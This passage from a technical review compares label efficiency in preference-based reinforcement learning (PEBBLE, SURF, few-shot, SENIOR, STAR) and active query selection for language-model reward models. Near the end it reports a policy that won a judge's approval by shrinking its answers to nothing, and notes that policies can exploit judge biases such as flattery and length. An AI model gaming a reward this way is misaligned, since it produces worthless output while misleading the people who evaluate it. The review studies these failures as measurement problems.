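Neither group compared SURF with the few-shot method, so the table can't show which of the two needs fewer labels. The methods also differ in how much behaviour the teacher watches per label. On Meta-World, the teacher watches 20 steps for each PEBBLE label, 50 for each few-shot label and 120 for each SURF label.

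### SURF's six-fold saving

The six-fold figure comes from dividing the 2,500 labels that Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE on Window Open by SURF's 400. But the two teachers judged almost the same amount of behaviour, since PEBBLE's 2,500 pairs of 10-step segments contain 50,000 steps and SURF's 400 pairs of 60-step segments contain 48,000. A person would probably still save some time with SURF, because each decision takes a moment however short the clips are, but the saving could be much less than six-fold.

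PEBBLE and SURF also collected labels on different schedules. PEBBLE's teacher answered 64 queries every 2,400 steps and finished after about 94,000 steps. SURF's teacher answered 10 queries every 5,000 steps and finished after 200,000 steps, so more of its labels could cover competent behaviour.

Another problem is that Lee and colleagues never used fewer than 2,500 labels on a Meta-World task, so they did not show that PEBBLE fails with 1,000. Other results on Window Open narrow the range only slightly. PEBBLE succeeded about 50% of the time with 400 labels in Park's experiments, and 20% of the time with 250 labels in Ni and colleagues' experiments. PEBBLE therefore needs more than 400 labels to match SURF, but the true ratio of PEBBLE's labels to SURF's could be anywhere between just over one and six.

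Comparing the methods at 400 labels each is sounder because both used the same timetable and selection rule. Two of PEBBLE's three authors also worked on SURF, so they knew how to run the baseline. SURF still had two small advantages. Its clips were 20% longer before cropping (60 steps against 50), and Park and colleagues used different confidence thresholds for different tasks. The comparison supports the claim that SURF learned more than PEBBLE from 400 correct labels on Window Open, but it doesn't show how many labels SURF saves.

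### The 20-fold saving from few-shot learning

The few-shot comparison is better controlled in one respect, because Hejna and Sadigh reran PEBBLE instead of relying on published results. They had to rerun it because only three of their six tasks (Button Press, Drawer Open and Sweep Into) appear in the PEBBLE paper. They also gave PEBBLE the same 25-step segments as their own method.

But they tested PEBBLE only with the few-shot method's budget and with 20 times as many labels, so five or ten times as many might have been enough. On the other hand, the few-shot method did almost as well with half its budget on Window Close, Door Unlock and Sweep Into, so the ratio on those tasks could be as high as 40.

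PEBBLE may also have done worse with few labels than it needed to, because Hejna and Sadigh left out its exploration stage. With 200 labels on Window Close, their version learned nothing useful. Ni and colleagues' version, which kept the exploration stage and used 50-step segments, succeeded 60% of the time with 250 labels. Because the settings differed, it is impossible to say how much exploration contributed, but PEBBLE can clearly do better with few labels than it did in the few-shot experiments.

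The largest qualification is that the 20-fold figure counts only labels for the new task, not the 1.5 million scripted labels from earlier tasks. The few-shot experiments used another 4,900 labels for the six new tasks, while PEBBLE used 98,000 for the same six. In total, the few-shot experiments used about 15 times as many labels as PEBBLE.

### When the earlier labels pay for themselves

Let L be the number of earlier labels, b the number a new task needs without them, and f the number it needs with them. If an earlier label costs c times as much as a new one, the earlier labels pay for themselves after n new tasks, where

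$$n = \frac{cL}{b - f}$$

If people had to give the earlier labels too, c would be 1.

| New tasks like | Labels with PEBBLE | Labels with few-shot | Labels saved per task | New tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window Close | 4,000 | 200 | 3,800 | 395 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 | 158 |
| Drawer Open | 20,000 | 1,000 | 19,000 | 79 |
| Sweep Into | 50,000 | 2,500 | 47,500 | 32 |

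At four seconds each, 1.5 million labels would take a person nearly 1,700 hours, so collecting them by hand isn't worthwhile for teaching a robot a few tasks. If an earlier label takes a hundredth as much effort as a new one, four tasks like Window Close are enough to make up for collecting the earlier labels.

Scripted labels take almost no effort once a reward function exists, but someone has to write that function for every kind of earlier task. The few-shot method saves about 4 hours of labelling on an easy task like Window Close and 53 hours on a hard one like Sweep Into. If the reward functions and example policies for ten earlier tasks take 100 hours to write, the method makes up that time after 24 easy tasks or two hard ones. If the reward functions already exist, as they do in Meta-World, it saves time from the first task.

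The number of labels saved by using earlier tasks also depends on which method the few-shot method is compared with, and PEBBLE is no longer the strongest alternative. SENIOR, combined with Meta-Reward-Net (MRN), succeeded 100% of the time on Window Close with 250 labels and no earlier tasks. The few-shot method used 200 labels. These results come from different papers with different clip lengths, but they suggest that using earlier tasks may now save far fewer labels on easy tasks than the comparison with PEBBLE implies.

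A smaller set of earlier labels might be enough. For Reacher, Hejna and Sadigh used 48,000 comparisons, 4,000 for each of 12 goals, all from random behaviour. But Reacher is a much simpler task, and they did not vary the amount of earlier data on Meta-World. When Wang and colleagues reduced the earlier data to at most 300 labels for PrefO2O's comparison, the few-shot method did poorly. The useful minimum for a robot arm is probably between those two amounts.

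### How to compare methods fairly

A fair comparison should give both methods the same number of queries and clips of the same length, and count skipped queries towards the budget. It should also plot performance over several budgets, because the ratio of labels the methods need depends on the target performance. Suppose method A reaches 50% success with 100 labels and 90% with 300, while method B needs 150 and 1,200. Method A then needs a third fewer labels than method B at the lower target and three quarters fewer at the higher one.

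Percentages in abstracts can measure something other than labels saved. In a sentence about feedback efficiency, Bai and colleagues describe STAR as 34.8% better than earlier methods. The figure compares its average score with MRN's at the same label budgets (0.941 against 0.698), so it doesn't mean that STAR needs 34.8% fewer labels. Ni and colleagues do compare numbers of labels. They report that SENIOR reduces the number needed at least four-fold, which they measured at four budgets but on only two tasks.

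For a fair comparison, each method needs its own tuning, with the same number of trial runs, because shared settings can favour whichever method they happen to suit. In the STAR experiments, feedback sessions were 5,000 steps apart on all tasks. Park and colleagues had spaced SURF's sessions 20,000 steps apart on Walker and Cheetah and 30,000 on Quadruped. If the sessions had the same number of queries, the labels would run out much earlier on STAR's schedule, and SURF's pseudo-labels would be based on judgements of less competent behaviour.

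Tuning also uses labels. Trying ten settings, with five runs per setting and 100 labels per run, takes 5,000 labels. A scripted teacher can supply these without human effort, but 100 labels from a person on a new task are enough for only one run. A method that works with its default settings is therefore more useful than its benchmark score indicates.

A run on a robot arm often either learns the task or fails completely, so comparisons based on a few runs are unreliable. Suppose one method learns the task in 80% of runs and another in 60%. With five runs each, the worse method does at least as well as the better one 36% of the time. With ten runs each, this happens 22% of the time.

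B-Pref's interquartile means and confidence intervals help, but an interquartile mean can hide failed runs. If six of eight runs succeed every time and two never do, the ordinary mean is 75% but the interquartile mean is 100%. Papers that report success rates this way should also report the share of failed runs.

The shaded bands around learning curves show different quantities in different papers, so they can't substitute for these intervals. Park, Lee and Ni each use the standard deviation. Ghosh and colleagues use the standard error, which for five runs is less than half the standard deviation, and Bai and colleagues use a 78% confidence interval.

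**Steps and labels.** A method can learn with fewer environment steps but no fewer labels, or with fewer labels but no fewer steps. In a simulator, steps take computing time, but a physical robot that takes ten steps a second needs about 28 hours for a million steps. Papers should therefore report both counts. When few-shot learning uses 200 labels on Window Close, the last labels arrive after about 125,000 steps, and the policy continues to improve afterwards, which a graph of performance against labels alone would not show.

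The comparison also depends on when performance is measured. *Residual Reward Models* reports interquartile means, but its box plot for Meta-World compares the methods at the step where the first of them reaches its best result. This favours methods that learn quickly and gives little information about how well the slower ones would eventually perform.

**Reference scores.** Dividing a method's score by that of an agent trained on the true reward makes results comparable across tasks, but a result of 1 doesn't mean that the method solved the task. STAR averaged 1.00 on three Meta-World tasks, although its success rate was 65% on Window Open and 81% on Sweep Into. If the reference agent had always succeeded, STAR could have averaged at most 0.82, even with 100% success on the third task. So the reference agent must have failed fairly often, even though the same kind of agent nearly always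 succeeded on Window Open in Park's experiments.

The comparison should include a teacher that makes mistakes, because mistakes can reverse the methods' ranking, as they did for SURF and PEBBLE.

Counting labels is less useful when methods use different kinds of human input. Hejna and Sadigh compared the few-shot method, using 200 labels, with Recursive Classification of Examples (RCE), which learns a task directly from examples of successful states, using 200 examples. On Cheetah Velocity, RCE learned more slowly and reached lower final performance, even with examples from an expert policy. With random states edited to have the right speed, it failed completely. Although the counts were equal, the examples take much more effort to collect, because genuine examples of running at a given speed require an agent that can already do it.

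### PEBBLE and SURF as baselines in 2025 and 2026

PEBBLE is still the standard baseline, but newer methods regularly beat it. The table combines the main results of two studies from 2025. Both used scripted teachers, correct labels and five runs per task. The STAR figures are fractions of the score achieved with the true reward, and the SENIOR figures are success rates.

| Method | Bai and colleagues, three locomotion tasks | Bai and colleagues, three arm tasks | Ni and colleagues, six arm tasks, 500,000 steps | Ni and colleagues, six arm tasks, 1 million steps |
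|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.70 | 0.36 | 48% | 53% |
| SURF | 0.55 | 0.31 | – | – |
| MRN | 0.78 | 0.61 | 50% | 54% |
| QPA | – | – | 45% | 53% |
| RUNE | – | – | 56% | 60% |
| RUNE with MRN | – | – | 59% | 70% |
| STAR | 0.88 | 1.00 | – | – |
| SENIOR with PEBBLE | – | – | 76% | 86% |
| SENIOR with MRN | – | – | 88% | 97% |

In both studies, the study's own method did much better than PEBBLE, but the results for the methods in between differ. MRN was far better than PEBBLE on arm tasks in the STAR study and almost level with it in the SENIOR study. The label budgets partly explain this, because MRN's advantage is largest when labels are scarce. Two of the three arm tasks in the STAR study had only 100 labels, while the SENIOR tasks had 250 or 1,000.

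QPA beat PEBBLE on all nine tasks in its own paper but only matched it on average in the SENIOR study. Results in that study varied widely by task. QPA succeeded 80% of the time on Handle Press, compared with 42% for PEBBLE, but only 26% of the time on Window Close, compared with 60% for PEBBLE. Some of this variation is probably chance, since each task had only five runs, but a user with one task to teach cannot count on QPA doing better than PEBBLE.

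The evidence for SURF is weaker than the evidence for PEBBLE. SURF came last in the STAR study, and Ni and colleagues left it out of their comparison. The STAR result is not fully independent of the earlier MRN comparison, in which SURF only matched PEBBLE on several tasks, because Fengshuo Bai and Yaodong Yang worked on both papers.

The 2026 results for SURF are mixed. In tests by Luu and colleagues, its pseudo-labels helped on Meta-World but lowered the average score on locomotion. In tests by Li, Kethireddy and Das, SURF often did worst of the methods compared when the labels had patterned errors. SURF's gains depend on the task and on accurate labels, and no recent study confirms the six-fold saving.

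Other studies use PEBBLE as the only preference-based baseline. Ghosh and colleagues matched or exceeded it on five Meta-World tasks with half the human labels, and all the versions in *Residual Reward Models* beat it on Meta-World. PEBBLE is therefore an easy baseline to beat, and a new method should also be compared with SENIOR on robot arms, STAR when labels are scarce, and QPA, DUO or PoLiCER on walking robots.

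### Which method to choose

A rough reward function is the first thing to look for when learning one new task. *Residual Reward Models* tried three: a handwritten guess, one written by a language model, and one inferred from demonstrations. On Meta-World, the language model's reward gave the highest success rate and the fastest learning, and the reward from demonstrations was slightly worse than the other two. In locomotion, the handwritten reward led to faster learning than the language model's.

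If no rough reward is available, PEBBLE's combination of off-policy learning and relabelling is still a good base. For a walking robot, it makes sense to explore before asking for labels and then to ask about recent behaviour, as QPA does. For a robot arm, SENIOR's selection rule and exploration bonus have better evidence behind them. They work well without MRN, which is too sensitive to wrong labels to be a safe default when people provide the labels. SURF's cropping is worth trying when preferences don't depend on brief events, but its pseudo-labels are worth adding only if they improve predictions on held-out labels.

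Few-shot learning is a good choice for many related tasks when a simulator already has reward functions for some of them and the new tasks involve similar objects and movements. Unsuitable earlier tasks can impair the agent's learning, so a user should first teach one new task both with the meta-learned weights and from scratch. If people would have to provide the labels for the earlier tasks, a reward model based on a vision-language model, such as Preference VLM, is a better starting point.

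With a noisy teacher, the first step should be to make the clips and instructions clearer, since reducing errors often helps more than doubling the number of labels. PEBBLE is a safer base than SURF or MRN, and adding RIME's filter is sensible if the errors are scattered. If they are concentrated on particular kinds of pair, the filter may make little difference or even do harm, so a run without it is needed for comparison. Feng and colleagues found DUO fairly robust to imperfect teachers, though not always better than QPA. Few-shot learning can also tolerate errors in up to about a quarter of answers.

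With fewer than 100 labels, the best choice depends on what other data exist:

- Recordings of varied behaviour make it possible to use OPRIDE or VOTP, which can work with about ten labels.
- A policy already trained on a family of tasks suits ANOLE, which can identify the intended task from ten answers.
- Labels from related tasks suit the few-shot method, with which one person taught Window Close in 64 queries.
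- With none of these, a walking robot is a realistic choice but a robot arm is a gamble. Bai and colleagues used STAR to teach a walker to march with a low centre of gravity, a cheetah to prowl and to jump high, and a hopper to do a backflip, with 50 human labels for each. On Window Open, STAR still failed about a third of the time with 100 correct labels.

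## Query selection and initialisation for language-model reward models

To train a reward model for a language model, labellers compare written answers instead of clips. Each query is a prompt with two answers, and the label records which answer the labeller judged better. The current policy usually generates several candidate answers to each prompt, so the program can choose both the prompt and the pair of answers to show. Sixteen candidates for one prompt make 120 possible pairs.

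The reward model starts as a language model already trained to predict the next word in a large body of text. A small new layer, the reward head, replaces its final layer and outputs one number, r̂(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. That number scores the whole answer, so the preference predictor compares two scores without adding up rewards over steps.

Reading two answers usually takes longer than watching two clips. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, allow five minutes per comparison. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons take one person about four years of full-time work.

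### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. RLHF normally trains a language model to earn high rewards while staying close to a frozen copy of its starting policy, π_ref. For any reward function, a formula gives the best policy under that restriction. Turning the formula round gives the reward function for which the current policy π would be the best:

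$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to its starting point. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. The usual preference loss then applies directly to the policy.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the preferred answer 20 times as likely as it was under π_ref and the other answer one-seventh as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are about 3 and −2, so the implied rewards differ by about 0.5 and the preferred answer has a 62% predicted chance of being chosen. Before training starts, π and π_ref are identical, so the implied rewards are all zero and a selection rule that relies on them cannot distinguish between pairs.

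### What the starting weights contribute

A reward network with random weights would have to learn to process text from comparisons alone, while one that starts from a language model mostly has to learn what people value. Gleave and Irving cite an earlier project that used 5,000 comparisons to train a language model to continue text in a requested style. People preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

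Starting from a language model already trained on preferences can work better still. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four kinds of reward model that estimate their own uncertainty, starting each from either a general Qwen3 language model or a version already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The score combined accuracy with well-founded confidence. No method was best throughout, and the starting model's size and earlier training mattered most. The two methods that keep the language model frozen and train only the head gained most from the preference-trained start. The preference pairs serve the same purpose as the earlier tasks in few-shot preference learning. *RewardUQ* did not test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better queries or better policies.

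Reward models also inherit biases from the language models used to initialise them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traced differences in what reward models favour to their base models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained reward models on different base models while controlling the source and quantity of the preference data. Members of an ensemble built on one base model would share such a bias, so their disagreement would not reveal it.

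### Why fine-tuned ensembles agree too much

Reward networks for robots make different predictions about unlabelled behaviour largely because they start from different random weights, whereas networks that start from the same language model differ at first only in their output heads.

Gleave and Irving tested query selection with an ensemble of reward models that all started from the same pre-trained weights (417 million parameters). Each member had a new random head and its own random half of the labels. Gleave and Irving trained all the layers on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The program repeatedly drew 16 pairs at random and picked one to label, up to 4,096 labels. The reward model was no more accurate when the program picked the pair with the least predictable label, the pair for which the members' predictions differed most, or the pair that a randomly chosen member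 rated highest than when it picked at random.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with those of a reward model trained on the full dataset, so that they knew the correct probability for every pair. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was only 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so even the largest ensemble's disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. They suspect a trade-off in which staying close to the starting model lets the networks learn from few labels but also keeps them close to one another.

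Later evidence supports this explanation. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models' rankings of answers agreed much less when the models had been pre-trained with different random seeds. When one model scored an answer highest, other models from the same pre-trained network tended to overrate it too.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much disagreement shared training removes. They trained small language models together for a fraction f of the run, then continued each one on the remaining data in a different order. Compared with fully independent models, the share of disagreement lost was about

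$$0.857\, f^{\,0.445}$$

Sharing half of the training between ensemble members removed about 63% of their disagreement, and sharing 90% removed about 82%. Disagreement was another two to four times smaller when the members trained only low-rank corrections to the shared weights. Penalising agreement increased disagreement, but mostly by making the individual models worse. These figures are for next-word prediction rather than rewards, but reward models usually share all of their pre-training, so there is little reason to expect them to disagree more without some other source of variety.

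### Random selection with online DPO

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested active selection on four small policies: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The policies had to learn to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow general instructions. Each policy first learned to imitate the preferred answers in 10,000 comparisons for its task. Training then repeated these steps:

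1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. The program keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, which it estimates from the average of −log π(y|x) over the answers. Because this quantity adds up over the words of an answer, prompts that call for long answers tend to score higher.
3. Among the answers to these prompts, it picks the pairs with the widest gap in DPO's implied reward.
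4. An automatic judge labels the pairs, and the policy trains on them.

The control runs had the same labelling and training budgets but drew pairs at random instead of using the selection rule. All runs trained for 625 steps on batches of 64 pairs and used each pair four times, which implies about 10,000 labels per run.

The judges were an older, weaker reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), one trained for safety (Beaver), and three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5. Each experiment also used the same judge to measure the win rate, which is how often the trained policy's answers beat those of its starting version. As a separate check, Oh and colleagues measured the change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

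Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and policy, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. The table shows some of the results, averaged over three runs, with benchmark changes in percentage points.

| Task | Judge | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
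| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Instructions | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6% | 61.5% | −9.4 | −9.5 |
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |

A high win rate did not always mean that the answers were good. In one example with Gemma and the Beaver judge, the average answer length fell from 206 characters to zero by step 500, while the win rate rose above 70%.

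Active selection avoided some of these collapses on harmlessness, and Oh and colleagues suggest that it may stabilise fragile training, but their results on general instructions don't support this. With DeBERTa as the judge, Llama's benchmark performance fell by 9.4 points with active selection and rose by 1.1 with random selection. Each setting had only three runs, so a single collapse can produce an average loss this large.

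Active selection also took 181 seconds per round of queries and training, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. This difference matters when a program supplies the labels, but three more minutes of computing per round adds little if a specialist spends five minutes on every comparison.

The selection rule may explain part of the result, because the pairs with the widest gap are those whose answer the policy already predicts most confidently. A label that confirms such a prediction has little effect on training, like one of SURF's pseudo-labels. Oh and colleagues adapted the rule from Muldrew and colleagues (2024), but *CoAct* (2026), which uses that rule as a baseline, describes it as choosing the least certain pairs. The experiment is therefore good evidence against this rule, but weak evidence against choosing pairs by disagreement, which it did not test.

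### Methods that beat random selection

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) avoids the problem of similar ensemble members by freezing the language model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and training only a linear reward head. The reward gap between two answers is then a weighted sum of known features, so the method can calculate a margin of error for it, much as in D-optimal design. The greedy rule subtracts the size of the estimated gap from this margin and selects the pair with the highest result for labelling.

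| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The greedy rule chooses B. A rule based only on the margin of error would choose A, although the better answer in that pair is already clear. A rule that picks the smallest gap would choose C, although the program has little left to learn about that pair.

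Zhao and Jun prove that the greedy rule can save many labels. Suppose each of d pairs depends on its own weight, and every gap is 1 except one, which is ε. Spreading labels evenly takes a number proportional to d/ε², while the greedy rule takes about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, the greedy rule uses half of its 200 labels on the closest pair. This helps if the aim is to rank every pair correctly, but choosing the worse of two nearly equal answers does little harm.

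They tested the rule on human comparisons from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, in batches of 50 queries and with 50 runs per method. Reward models trained on the queries it chose predicted held-out labels more accurately than those trained with five alternatives, including random selection. D-optimal design did well early but then stopped improving, while choosing queries with the smallest gap started slowly and almost caught up.

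The reward models then picked the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored their choices. The greedy rule scored higher than all five alternatives at three label budgets, though some confidence intervals included zero. Zhao and Jun report each lead as a percentage of the alternative's gain over picking an answer at random, which can make a small difference look large. For example, if random picks score 1.00, the alternative 1.10 and the greedy rule 1.12, the reported improvement is 20%.

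*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) places a Bayesian belief over only the roughly 512 weights of the reward head. The Laplace approximation gives this belief a covariance of H⁻¹, where H measures how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. Leaving out the 70 million weights of the underlying Pythia language model keeps H manageable.

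Each query compares two answers. To choose the first, the program samples one set of head weights from its belief distribution and takes the answer that scores highest under those weights. It chooses the second using a weighted mixture of two scores, one that favours strong answers and one that favours answers whose chance of beating the first is most uncertain. The weight on strength is α, which ranges from 0 to 1.

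A reward model called PairRM supplied the labels. The figures below are the trained reward model's accuracy on new comparisons. Those for 1,400 labels are averages over three runs, and those for 3,500 labels come from a single run.

| Selection | 1,400 labels | 3,500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| α = 0 (uncertainty only) | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| α = 0.2 | 58.5% | 58.9% |
| α = 0.5 | 59.7% | 61.6% |
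| α = 0.8 | 57.7% | 61.5% |
| α = 1 (strength only) | 59.3% | 63.5% |

Every version of the duel did better than random pairs, but accuracy was low throughout, given that guessing would score 50%. Ignoring uncertainty when choosing the rival did no harm with 1,400 labels and worked best with 3,500, so much of the gain may come from comparing good answers with one another rather than uncertain ones.

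The largest reported gain comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). A 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy generates 16 answers to each prompt, and the pair selected for labelling is the one on which 100 reward heads disagree most. Each head includes a small random network that is never trained, so the heads keep giving different rewards wherever the labels don't correct them. This restores some of the variety lost when the heads share a starting model. For a prompt asking whether a text was positive or negative, this method selected "positive" and "Neutral", while the pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

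With fewer than 20,000 simulated labels, this method matched a baseline that used 200,000. Query selection accounts for only part of the tenfold reduction in labels, because the baseline collected all its labels on the starting policy's answers, while this method updated the policy after every 64 queries. A version with the same frequent updates but random pairs also clearly beat the baseline, and choosing pairs by disagreement improved results further. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

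### Explaining the conflicting results

Oh and colleagues argue that careful query selection adds little because modern language models are already so capable. Results across model sizes don't fit this explanation well, since selection helped with 70 million and 9 billion parameters but not with several sizes in between. The quality of the uncertainty estimate fits the results better. Oh and colleagues relied on a single policy's confidence, and the uncertainty estimates from Gleave and Irving's ensemble predicted its errors poorly. A linear head on frozen features and heads with fixed random parts both give more useful estimates when starting from a shared pretrained model. This explanation remains a hypothesis because nobody has yet varied only the quality of the uncertainty estimate on a single task.

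How much a selection rule helps also depends on the candidate pool. Oh and colleagues suggest that answers from the current policy are already relevant, so random pairs are informative enough. This is consistent with QPA's results on walking robots, where random queries about recent behaviour beat queries chosen by disagreement from older experience. But when many candidate answers make the same point in different words, a good rule avoids wasting labels on them. Agnihotri and Jain point out that people often label one fixed batch before training starts. Early labels then can't guide the choice of later queries, and the queries can't include answers from the improved policy.

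Differences in label budget may explain some of the conflict. Oh and colleagues compared policies after about 10,000 labels, so their comparison would miss a benefit that appeared at 500 labels and later faded. In Asghari and colleagues' experiments, however, the estimated saving grew with the number of labels.

The positive results from Zhao and Jun and from Cercola and colleagues mainly concern reward-model accuracy, while Oh and colleagues measured the trained policy, so both sets of findings could be right. Picking the best of eight existing answers tests whether the rewards are useful, but a policy in training can also find new answers that the reward model overrates.

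The choice of judge can change the outcome as well. Active selection had the higher harmlessness win rate for all three policies when Beaver was the judge, but for none when GPT-5-mini was. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that five high-quality reward models still had biases related to length, flattery, overconfidence, the style of particular models and the order of answers. When the same judge supplies the labels and the final score, as in both Oh's and Asghari's experiments, a policy can score higher by exploiting such biases. A sounder test would use a different judge for the final score and have a person read a sample of the answers, which would have exposed Gemma's empty ones.
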